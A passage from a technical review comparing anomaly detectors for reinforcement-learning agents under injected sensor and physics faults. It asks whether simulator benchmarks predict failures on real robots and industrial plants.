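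The table averages results over the light, medium and strong noise levels. PEDM+C and DEXTER+C are the CUSUM versions, and their columns give the average number of steps to an alarm. A missed fault counts as about 200 steps, so a value near 200 means the detector caught almost no faults.

| Task and noise | PEDM AUROC | DEXTER AUROC | DEEDEE AUROC | PEDM+C steps | DEXTER+C steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
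| *Noise in observations* | | | | | |
| CartPole, first-order | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 157 | 17 |
| CartPole, second-order | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 135 | 17 |
| Acrobot, first-order | 0.53 | 0.90 | – | 140 | 18 |
| Acrobot, second-order | 0.54 | 0.86 | – | 189 | 23 |
| Reacher, first-order | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 20 | 31 |
| Reacher, second-order | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 198 | 127 |
| *Noise in states* | | | | | |
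| CartPole, first-order | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 44 | 25 |
| CartPole, second-order | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 73 | 27 |
| Reacher, first-order | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 195 | 197 |
| Reacher, second-order | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 199 | 74 |

DEXTER's best result was 0.99, on strong first-order noise in Acrobot, where DEXTER+C needed eight steps. DEXTER did better than PEDM in 28 of the 30 tests used for the table, but its advantage often disappears in Reacher.

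The changepoint detectors averaged 0.72 to 0.73 on observation noise in CartPole and Acrobot. This is 0.15 to 0.20 higher than PEDM, though Nasvytis and colleagues describe it as only marginally better. In Reacher, both performed close to chance.

All of these figures are harder to interpret because Nasvytis and colleagues report whichever is larger, the AUROC or one minus the AUROC. They reason that an unusually low score is also a sign of change. A detector whose scores fall after the onset, with an AUROC of 0.10, therefore appears in the table with 0.90. This means they use the labels to choose the direction, which can differ for each fault. In practice, an operator would need to know the direction in advance or watch for both.

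This conversion could explain why PEDM did well on first-order noise in Reacher. Such noise makes the next reading easier to predict, so PEDM's errors should fall, and an AUROC of 0.16 would appear as 0.84. But PEDM+C raised an alarm after only 20 steps there, and its published rule responds only to rising scores. Either the errors rose for a reason the paper does not give, or the code also checks for falling scores. Publishing the AUROC before conversion would show whether the errors rose or fell.

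DEEDEE improved on DEXTER mainly in Reacher. Averaged over CartPole and Reacher, DEEDEE's AUROC was 0.86 on observation noise and 0.79 on state noise, compared with 0.81 and 0.70 for DEXTER. In CartPole alone, the gain was less than 0.02 for each type of noise. DEEDEE beat DEXTER in six of the 12 observation-noise tests and tied with it in another at 0.93, which Aljaafari and colleagues count as a seventh win. PEDM beat DEEDEE on strong first-order noise in Reacher, with 0.87 against 0.82, although they write that DEEDEE beat PEDM in all 12 tests.

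They also tested DEEDEE's two statistics separately. On observation noise, the window's mean alone averaged 0.78 and the similarity measure alone 0.82. The mean can detect correlation even though it ignores the order of the values, because independent errors largely cancel out over ten steps and correlated errors do not. The mean of ten independent errors has a standard deviation 0.32 times that of a single error, compared with 0.92 times for first-order noise with φ = 0.95 and 0.68 times for second-order noise. After the onset, the window's mean therefore moves much further from its usual value.

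### Mild and severe changes to actions and physics

These are the averages for PEDM and DEXTER over the five action, mass and force faults that Nasvytis and colleagues reran.

| Task and setting | PEDM AUROC | DEXTER AUROC | PEDM+C steps | DEXTER+C steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, minor | 0.65 | 0.75 | 142 | 45 |
| CartPole, severe | 0.96 | 0.62 | 1.7 | 85 |
| Reacher, minor | 0.64 | 0.73 | 200 | 50 |
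| Reacher, severe | 0.89 | 0.68 | 169 | 71 |

They conclude that DEXTER and DEXTER+C are generally better on minor changes, and PEDM and PEDM+C on severe ones. The AUROCs support this except on the severe change to Reacher's body mass, where DEXTER scored 0.73 and PEDM 0.56. The alarms support it only in CartPole, where PEDM+C caught every severe fault within three steps on average. In Reacher, DEXTER+C was faster than PEDM+C on four of the five severe faults.

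PEDM's Reacher results are hard to reconcile. On the severe outside force, its AUROC was 0.98, but PEDM+C took 201 steps, so it practically never raised an alarm. The severe action offset gave similar results, with an AUROC of 0.98 and 192 steps. The threshold may have been so high that even clearly raised scores did not reach it. Alternatively, PEDM's errors may have fallen. For example, a strong constant force might pin the arm in place, making its motion easy to predict. The AUROC would then be high only because of the conversion.

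DEXTER's need for a full window of readings may explain its lower scores on severe faults in CartPole, where the pole can fall early, but it does not explain the drop from 0.73 to 0.68 in Reacher. Reacher's arm cannot fall over, so severe faults don't cut the episode short. In a 200-step episode with a random onset, the window includes some normal readings for only about 9 of 100 abnormal steps, for minor and severe faults alike.

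DEXTER may miss a severe fault if the resulting motion resembles normal motion. For example, when a strong force holds the arm still, the arm's readings resemble those of an arm that has reached its target.

DEXTER's AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.76 on all ten minor faults, and DEXTER+C took between 42 and 54 steps to raise an alarm on each. This uniformity raises a further doubt, because a weak motor, a heavier body and a sideways force should not all be equally easy to detect in two such different tasks. The cause may be elapsed time, as it may be for DEXTER's nearly identical scores in Pusher. Measuring DEXTER+C's null delay on clean episodes would show whether it would have raised these alarms without a fault.

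### Two different scores for the same test

Aljaafari and colleagues repeated the comparison on the Haider group's injected faults, replacing CartPole with Pusher. DEEDEE and DEXTER were nearly tied in Pusher, both averaging 0.84. In Reacher, DEEDEE averaged 0.69, but DEXTER's average depends on which paper's figures are used.

| DEXTER on Reacher's body mass | Minor | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Nasvytis and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.73 |
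| Aljaafari and colleagues, table | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The higher pair, 0.85 and 0.88, is probably a copying error. The later paper seems to reuse the earlier results, since the other eight DEXTER scores for Reacher are identical in the two papers, as are all ten PEDM scores. It also lists the same 0.85 and 0.88 for DEXTER on body mass in Pusher. Its text gives yet another score, 0.76, for DEXTER on body mass in Reacher.

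With the original figures, DEXTER's Reacher average falls from 0.73 to 0.71. DEEDEE then trails DEXTER across both tasks by about 0.014 instead of 0.028, a gap small enough to call the two detectors tied.

In separate tests of DEEDEE's statistics on Reacher, the similarity measure averaged 0.52, close to guessing, while the mean reached 0.67. DEEDEE's response to these faults therefore depends almost entirely on the arm's position, and very little on how its readings change within the window.

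### No detector best on every fault

The table gives matched-time averages over the nine LunarLander faults in the first OOD-RL-Bench paper.

| Detector | AUROC | False alarm rate at 95% detection (time steps) |
|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 0.378 |
| Window statistics | 0.839 | 0.384 |
| Kernel density estimation | 0.730 | 0.609 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 0.642 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 0.668 |
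| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 0.743 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 0.742 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 0.806 |

Window statistics had the highest AUROC on noise, dropout and shuffled readings, at 0.998 or more on each. Kernel density estimation was best on the regime switch, at 0.997, and on the stuck actuator. PEDM was best on the remaining faults, which were delayed observations and the three versions of scaled motion. Mahalanobis distance was not best on any fault, although Mittag and colleagues had expected it to do well on noisy and displaced readings.

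PEDM ranks first because of the two hardest faults, delayed observations and motion scaled only while the main engine fires, where it leads window statistics by about 0.16 and 0.15. Both detectors average 0.933 over the other seven faults. Their ranking therefore depends on how many hard, action-related faults the designers include. An engineer worried mostly about failing sensors would have little reason to prefer PEDM.

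### Six environments and ten policies

The extension of OOD-RL-Bench is the most carefully controlled of these comparisons. Mittag and colleagues trained ten policies in each of six environments and tested 15 detectors, including PEDM, DEXTER and DEXTER+C. They set the severity of each fault without looking at any detector's results, and chose their three main comparisons in advance.

Their own detector, ACTI, came first with an AUROC of 0.958 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.953 to 0.963). It compares a model that predicts forwards in time with one that predicts backwards. At 95 per cent detection, it raised false alarms on 12.8 per cent of time steps. ACTI was significantly better than PEDM on AUROC, AUPRC and false alarms. These scores aren't comparable with the LunarLander averages above, because the extension uses only the four faults that worked in all six environments.

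ACTI-Forward, the version without the backward model, did not differ significantly from ACTI on AUROC, and it had a better AUPRC and a shorter delay. Without this comparison, Mittag and colleagues would probably have attributed ACTI's lead to the backward model.

Their pilot study shows how misleading a weaker protocol can be. Including the agent's actions seemed to raise AUROC by 0.09 with one policy and ordinary within-episode scoring. The gain fell to 0.010 with ten policies and matched-time scoring, although the actions also shortened the detection delay by six steps. On clean runs, eight of the 15 detectors distinguished the steps after a fictitious onset from those before it. Most differences between detectors in the older papers are smaller than 0.09 or not much larger, and none of those papers made this clean-run check.

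Mittag and colleagues also extended ACTI with a score for unusual combinations of state and action, and found no discernible benefit. But no injector in OOD-RL-Bench starts the agent in an unfamiliar place without changing anything else, so the result does not address the criticism by Prashant and colleagues that detectors of changed transitions miss unfamiliar states.

### Which results recur

Abrupt sensor faults are easier to detect than changes to the physics in the two suites that test both, by Danesh and Fern and by Mittag and colleagues. Detectors that predict the next state tend to miss different faults from those that use window statistics. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of detector but leave testing the combination to future work.

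New detectors also tend to do best on the scenarios their inventors designed. RIQN, PEDM and DEXTER each came first in the paper that introduced them, but RIQN and PEDM did much worse on the next group's scenarios. This need not be deliberate, since researchers naturally build tests for the weakness they want to fix. Results are more trustworthy when the group has no detector of its own in the comparison, as in the first OOD-RL-Bench paper, or when it committed to its comparisons in advance.

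The table below gives the strongest detector family for each type of perturbation. The scores come from different suites, so they are comparable only within a row that names a single suite or task.

| Perturbation | Strongest family so far | Weaker family | Do the suites disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt sensor faults: noise, dropout, shutdown, shuffling | Window statistics (0.998 or more in OOD-RL-Bench); forecasts from past observations (0.99 for RIQN) | Random forest (0.82) | No |
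| Sensor noise that becomes correlated | Window statistics (DEEDEE 0.86, DEXTER 0.81) | PEDM (0.62) | Partly: PEDM equals them on first-order noise in Reacher |
| Correlated noise in the state | Window statistics (DEEDEE 0.79, DEXTER 0.70) | PEDM (0.57) | Untested: both papers use the same baseline results |
| Delayed observations | PEDM (0.70) | Window statistics (0.53) | Untested: only OOD-RL-Bench includes them |
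| Altered or stuck actions | PEDM on severe faults in CartPole and Reacher (0.94 to 1.00) | DEXTER on the same faults (0.55 to 0.71) | Yes: density estimation leads on the stuck actuator (0.92), and DEXTER beats PEDM on weakened or strengthened actions in Pusher |
| Changed body mass | DEXTER on minor changes (0.71 to 0.75); PEDM on the severe change in CartPole (0.90) | PEDM on minor changes (0.60 to 0.64) | Yes: DEXTER leads on the severe change in Reacher |
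| Motion scaled at every step | PEDM (0.93), closely followed by window statistics (0.90) | CUSUM, Lyapunov divergence | Untested: only OOD-RL-Bench includes it |
| Physics changed so much that the agent fails | Spread of Q-values in CartPole (means of 0.69 to 0.88) | Spread of actions in Pendulum (0.57 to 0.68) | Unclear: most detectors faced different changes |

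## Judging whether injected shifts predict performance in deployment

The published suites rank detectors on faults injected into a simulator. An engineer choosing a detector for a real robot needs to know whether those rankings hold for faults that nobody designed. This can be tested directly by running the same detectors on injected faults and on recorded real ones, with the same false alarm limit, and comparing the results.

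Detectors might rank in the same order on a benchmark as in deployment, even if the share of faults each one catches differs. Engineers can then use the benchmark to choose a detector, but not to estimate how many faults that detector will miss in deployment.

### A humanoid robot in simulation and on hardware

In *RAPT*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) came close to this test with a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. They used reinforcement learning to train policies for walking, throwing and two dances. Their detector, also called RAPT, reconstructs the robot's readings from recent history. It raises an alarm if the error in any one reading, or the average error, is unusually large.

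The RAPT study injected 15 kinds of fault in simulation. On the real robot, it recorded 15 normal runs and 63 runs with a fault, such as a push, an extra load, delayed readings or a failed motor. It compared RAPT with an isolation forest and two neural detectors: LSTM-VAE, a recurrent autoencoder, and Deep SVDD, which maps normal data close to a single point and scores new data by its distance from that point.

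| Detector | Simulation: faults caught | Hardware: faults caught | Hardware: normal runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPT | 75% | 54 of 63 | 1 of 15 |
| LSTM-VAE | 32% | 18 of 63 | 2 of 15 |
| Isolation forest | 18% | 16 of 63 | 2 of 15 |
| Deep SVDD | 14% | 18 of 63 | 9 of 15 |

RAPT leads by a wide margin in both settings. The other three detectors caught almost the same number of hardware faults, so their order means little, although Deep SVDD's false alarms make it clearly the worst. This is encouraging but thin evidence that simulation results predict performance on hardware. With four detectors, a simulation ranking unrelated to hardware performance would still put the best one first a quarter of the time, and Munn and colleagues compared their own detector with alternatives they had set up themselves.

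A fifth detector, PatchAD, did relatively better on hardware. In simulation, it detected 18 per cent of faults, far behind RAPT. On the 27 hardware runs long enough for its window, it detected 42 per cent and RAPT detected 67 per cent.

The detection rates in simulation and on hardware are not directly comparable, because the mix of faults differed and the false alarm rates may have differed too. The simulation thresholds allowed a false alarm in 0.5 per cent of normal episodes. On hardware, there was one false alarm in 15 runs, which is consistent with a true rate from 0.2 to 32 per cent. Confirming a rate below 0.5 per cent would take about 600 normal runs without an alarm.

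The researchers staged the hardware faults on real motors and sensors, with at least one exception. While setting up the robot, Munn and colleagues found that RAPT flagged wrist motors that had been badly tuned by mistake. This is a single anecdote, and neither their trials nor the suites from Danesh and Fern to OOD-RL-Bench measure how many unplanned failures a detector catches.

### Industrial plants

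Industrial plants offer more data, but only as an analogy, because the studies below do not monitor agents trained by reinforcement learning.

In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) applied the same disturbances to recordings from a simulated chemical plant and from a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium. The 11 detectors included isolation forests and Hotelling's T², which is essentially Mahalanobis distance. The table gives the share of disturbed time steps that the best detector of each type flagged when false alarms were limited to 0.1 per cent of normal steps.

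| Disturbance | Classical: simulator | Classical: real plant | Neural: simulator | Neural: real plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating flow | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Small changes to control settings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Unstable control loop | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Related sensors shifted together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Sensors losing precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
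| Old readings replayed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The neural detectors did far worse on the real plant, while the best classical detector did worse only on the oscillating flow. The detectors' ranking carried over better than their detection rates did. The rank correlation between the two plants was 0.745 by AUROC and 0.650 at the 0.1 per cent false alarm limit, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Blakely claims only a positive association, because the statistical significance depends on how the results are pooled.

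Because the disturbances were artificial in both plants' data, the study tests whether results hold when the normal data changes, but not whether artificial faults resemble real ones. The two plants also run different processes, so simulation may not have caused the drop. The test data came from the period the detectors were trained on, which may have affected the neural detectors differently from the simpler ones.

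Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, tested 30 detectors on data from two real pilot plants. Average scores were far below those usually reported for the simulator that Blakely also used. Which detector did best depended on the metric and the plant. Hartung, Franks and colleagues had earlier tested detectors only on the simulator and recommended those based on reconstruction errors. The real data did not support such a clear recommendation.

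Researchers now have more real data for repeating such tests. *NoBOOM* (2025) provides labelled recordings from chemical processes, including one running at BASF, and warns that simulated data are generally not a sufficient replacement.

### The case for injection

Recorded faults can be difficult to label. Bearing wear, for example, has no exact onset, so an expert has to decide where the abnormal data begin. Goswami, Challu and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Time-series Anomaly Detection*, describe such labelling as expensive, subjective and prone to error. Without a known onset, a detection delay of ten steps may only reflect where the expert put the label.

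Real faults are also rare. If a robot has a certain fault once every 1,000 operating hours, collecting 20 examples takes 20,000 hours, or more than two years of continuous running. The examples will differ in severity, so they cannot show how severe a fault must be to be detected. An injector can produce 20 examples at each of five severities in an afternoon.

Some faults are too dangerous to stage at full strength on a real robot. Munn and colleagues had to stop many faulty runs early for safety, so PatchAD often had too little data. In simulation, researchers can let the robot fall. They can also repeat the same episode without the fault, which they can't do exactly on a real machine.

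Injection is particularly useful for finding faults that a detector misses. If a detector misses a large, isolated sensor fault in a noise-free simulator, there is good reason to doubt that it will find the same fault on a noisy robot. A high score is less informative because the fault may be easier to detect in the simulator than on the robot.

### Where injected faults differ from real ones

Most suites inject one fault at a time, but real faults can occur together and partly hide each other. If CartPole's motor pushes at half strength while the angular velocity sensor reads twice the true value, a push changes the velocity reading by about the normal amount, so a detector that compares only commands with velocity readings would register little error. The pole's angle would still reveal the mismatch if the angle sensor works.

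Injected faults also tend to last until the end of the episode, while a real fault, such as a robot brushing against a cable, may last a fraction of a second. *FactoryNet* (2026) gives detection results by fault type on voraus-AD, a set of recordings from a robot arm. One neural detector had an AUROC of 0.958 when an axis carried extra weight, but only 0.676 when the arm hit cables and 0.718 when it lost the can it was holding. A benchmark with only lasting faults would not reveal this weakness. It would also favour detectors that smooth their scores over time. ACTI-Forward averages its score over 20 steps, so a fault that raises the score for only three steps raises the average by 15 per cent of that increase.

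Brief faults would be easy to include because the injectors in OOD-RL-Bench accept an optional end step. Mittag and colleagues let their faults run to the end of the episode.

Nasvytis and colleagues inject noise that is correlated over time, which partly addresses the objection that real sensor errors are not independent from one step to the next. But they generate the noise separately for each sensor's readings, while a failing power supply could disturb several sensors at once. They list this as a limitation, along with having tested only in simulation. An engineer could make the noise more realistic by measuring the errors of the actual sensors and matching their correlation over time and across sensors.

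Simple simulators make normal data unusually easy to predict. In noise-free CartPole, an accurate model could detect heavier gravity even if the extra gravity adds only 0.002 radians per second to the pole's angular velocity at each step. With a real sensor whose typical error is 0.01 radians per second, that change would be too small to detect from any single step, so a detector would have to combine evidence over many steps.

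An injector can also change exactly what a detector measures. The regime switch in OOD-RL-Bench shifts every reading and widens its spread. If LunarLander's eight readings were uncorrelated, the switch at full severity would raise the average Mahalanobis score from 8 to 56. Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.981 on this fault, and kernel density estimation does even better, but these scores mostly confirm that both methods can detect the unusual values they are built to find.

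When Blakely fixed sensors at an abnormal value, a detector that measures how fast readings change had an AUROC of about 0.44, because a fixed reading changes less than a normal one. A detector that compares the levels of the readings scored 1.00 on the same fault. Whether a benchmark includes this fault could therefore change which detector looks better.

Designers can reduce this problem by choosing faults before they choose detectors. Blakely derived the disturbances from a safety analysis of how the plant's control actions could become unsafe. For a robot, designers could draw the faults from maintenance records.

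### Analogies from time-series and image benchmarks

Researchers in other fields have examined whether artificial tests predict performance on natural data. Goswami and colleagues used injected anomalies to choose a detector for unlabeled data. They inserted nine types of anomaly into more than 275 time series and trained over 5,000 models. They combined the scores on injected anomalies with two other signals, prediction error and agreement between detectors. The combined method chose detectors about as well as a method that used labels for part of the data.

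This supports using injection as one source of evidence, with some reservations. The result applies to the combined signals, and Goswami and colleagues found that the individual signals varied in how well they predicted real performance. They measured performance with point-adjusted F1, which a single lucky alarm can inflate, and some of the anomalies in their test data were synthetic. *RAMSeS* (2026) also objects that the method assumes synthetic anomalies resemble real ones.

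Wu and Keogh argued in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* that many standard test series are trivial because a single line of code can find the anomaly. Their replacement archive of 250 series contains both natural anomalies and realistic synthetic ones, so they were not objecting to artificial anomalies as such.

The reinforcement learning suites may have a similar problem. DEEDEE does roughly as well with two statistics as DEXTER does with 794. Aljaafari and colleagues suggest this is because many kinds of anomaly affect trajectories through a few simple statistics. The injected faults may instead be simpler than real ones, and tests on recorded faults could help distinguish these explanations. Aljaafari and colleagues also ask whether DEEDEE mainly detects the onset of noise, whatever its type, but that cannot explain its scores on correlated noise, because noise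 is present in those tests from the first step.

Evidence from image classifiers is mixed. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 204 models and found that robustness to synthetic changes, such as added noise, often carried over little or not at all to natural changes in the data. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, found that some gains carried over to certain changes, such as texture, but not to others, such as geography. Both studies measured classification accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence about detectors, but they suggest that an artificial test is most useful when it closely resembles the real change.

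### Harmless changes

Even a perfectly realistic injector labels only when something changed, not whether the change made the agent unsafe. Suppose a robot meets 100 changes, 20 of which would make it fail. Detector A raises an alarm for all 100, and detector B only for those 20.

| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Changes detected | 100% | 20% |
| Harmful changes detected | 100% | 100% |
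| Alarms for harmless changes | 80 | 0 |

A standard benchmark would rank A far above B, although an operator who has to stop the robot at every alarm would prefer B.

*Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) tested how well the unfamiliarity of a robot's surroundings predicts failure, using two policies and various changes to the surroundings. For each change, an anomaly detector checked the first observation of at least 20 real episodes, and the predicted success rate was one minus the share it flagged. The rank correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.6 for one policy and 0.8 for the other, and the predictions were off by about 20 percentage points on average. The anomaly rate was useful for finding the riskier changes, but too imprecise to decide whether a particular change was safe.

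In a simulator, experimenters can measure the harm an injected change causes by comparing each run with an otherwise identical run without the change, and noting whether the agent crashes, fails the task or earns much less reward. If the environment is random, they can estimate the probability of failure by repeating the run several times from the moment the change begins. A benchmark can then report one detection rate for all changes and another for those that cause harm.

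Alarms for harmless changes are still somewhat useful. The badly tuned wrist motors on the humanoid robot were worth fixing whether or not they would have made it fall, and a slightly worn joint may fail later. Such alarms could go to a maintenance log instead of stopping the robot. Doing so would require a separate threshold or a second detector that estimates harm, because the size of an anomaly score does not reliably indicate how dangerous a change is.

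### Checks before deployment

An engineer can test several of these weaknesses before relying on a detector.

Researchers should choose window lengths, smoothing and other settings on some types of fault and report results on others. Testing a new severity of a familiar fault is not enough, because a new type of fault may change the ranking of detectors more than a new machine does. In Blakely's study, about 20 per cent of detector pairs changed order between the simulator and the real plant. Between two disturbances, about 26 per cent of pairs changed order in the simulator and 29 per cent on the real plant.

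Detectors in OOD-RL-Bench work only from trajectory records, so Mittag and colleagues allow experimenters to replay fault logs from real machines as input. The log should come from the same policy as the normal data, or the detector may react to the difference between policies. If it is unclear when the fault began, experimenters can leave out the steps between the last time the machine was known to work and the first time it was known to be faulty.

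Experimenters can also use a logged fault to test an injector by making the injector imitate the fault in a normal log, then comparing each detector's scores on the imitation with its scores on the real event. If a detector easily finds the imitation but misses the original, the injector has added a clue that the real fault lacks. In a related approach, *ARGUS* (2026), a system for monitoring particle physics equipment, lets users add failures they have observed to the injected set and measure performance again.

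Faults should also be tested in pairs. Nine injectors give 36 pairs, few enough to test them all at one severity. The two faults should sometimes start together and sometimes apart, because once a detector has raised an alarm for the first, the test can't show whether it would have noticed the second. Pairs with a common cause, such as a low battery that weakens the motors and disturbs the sensors, deserve the most attention.

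Benchmarks should measure false alarms over long periods of normal operation. A rate per time step can be misleading because the length of a step varies between machines. If 0.1 per cent of steps raised a false alarm, Blakely's plant, which takes a reading every 30 seconds, would have about three false alarms a day. A robot that takes 50 readings per second would have about 4,300 such steps a day, though many might belong to the same alarm.

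RAPT raised one false alarm in 15 normal runs. It came in a ten-minute run, the longest length tested, so the normal runs totalled at most two and a half hours. An engineer would need about three days of normal operation without a false alarm to show with 95 per cent confidence that a detector averages less than one a day, assuming that false alarms occur independently at a constant rate.

Those days should include everything the machine normally does. Over 96 per cent of the segments in Blakely's plant recording were steady operation, and none were startups or shutdowns, so the study cannot show how the detectors would behave during either. For a robot, the test should cover starting, stopping, charging, different floors and changes of operator. Some of the data should come from days after the engineer set the threshold.
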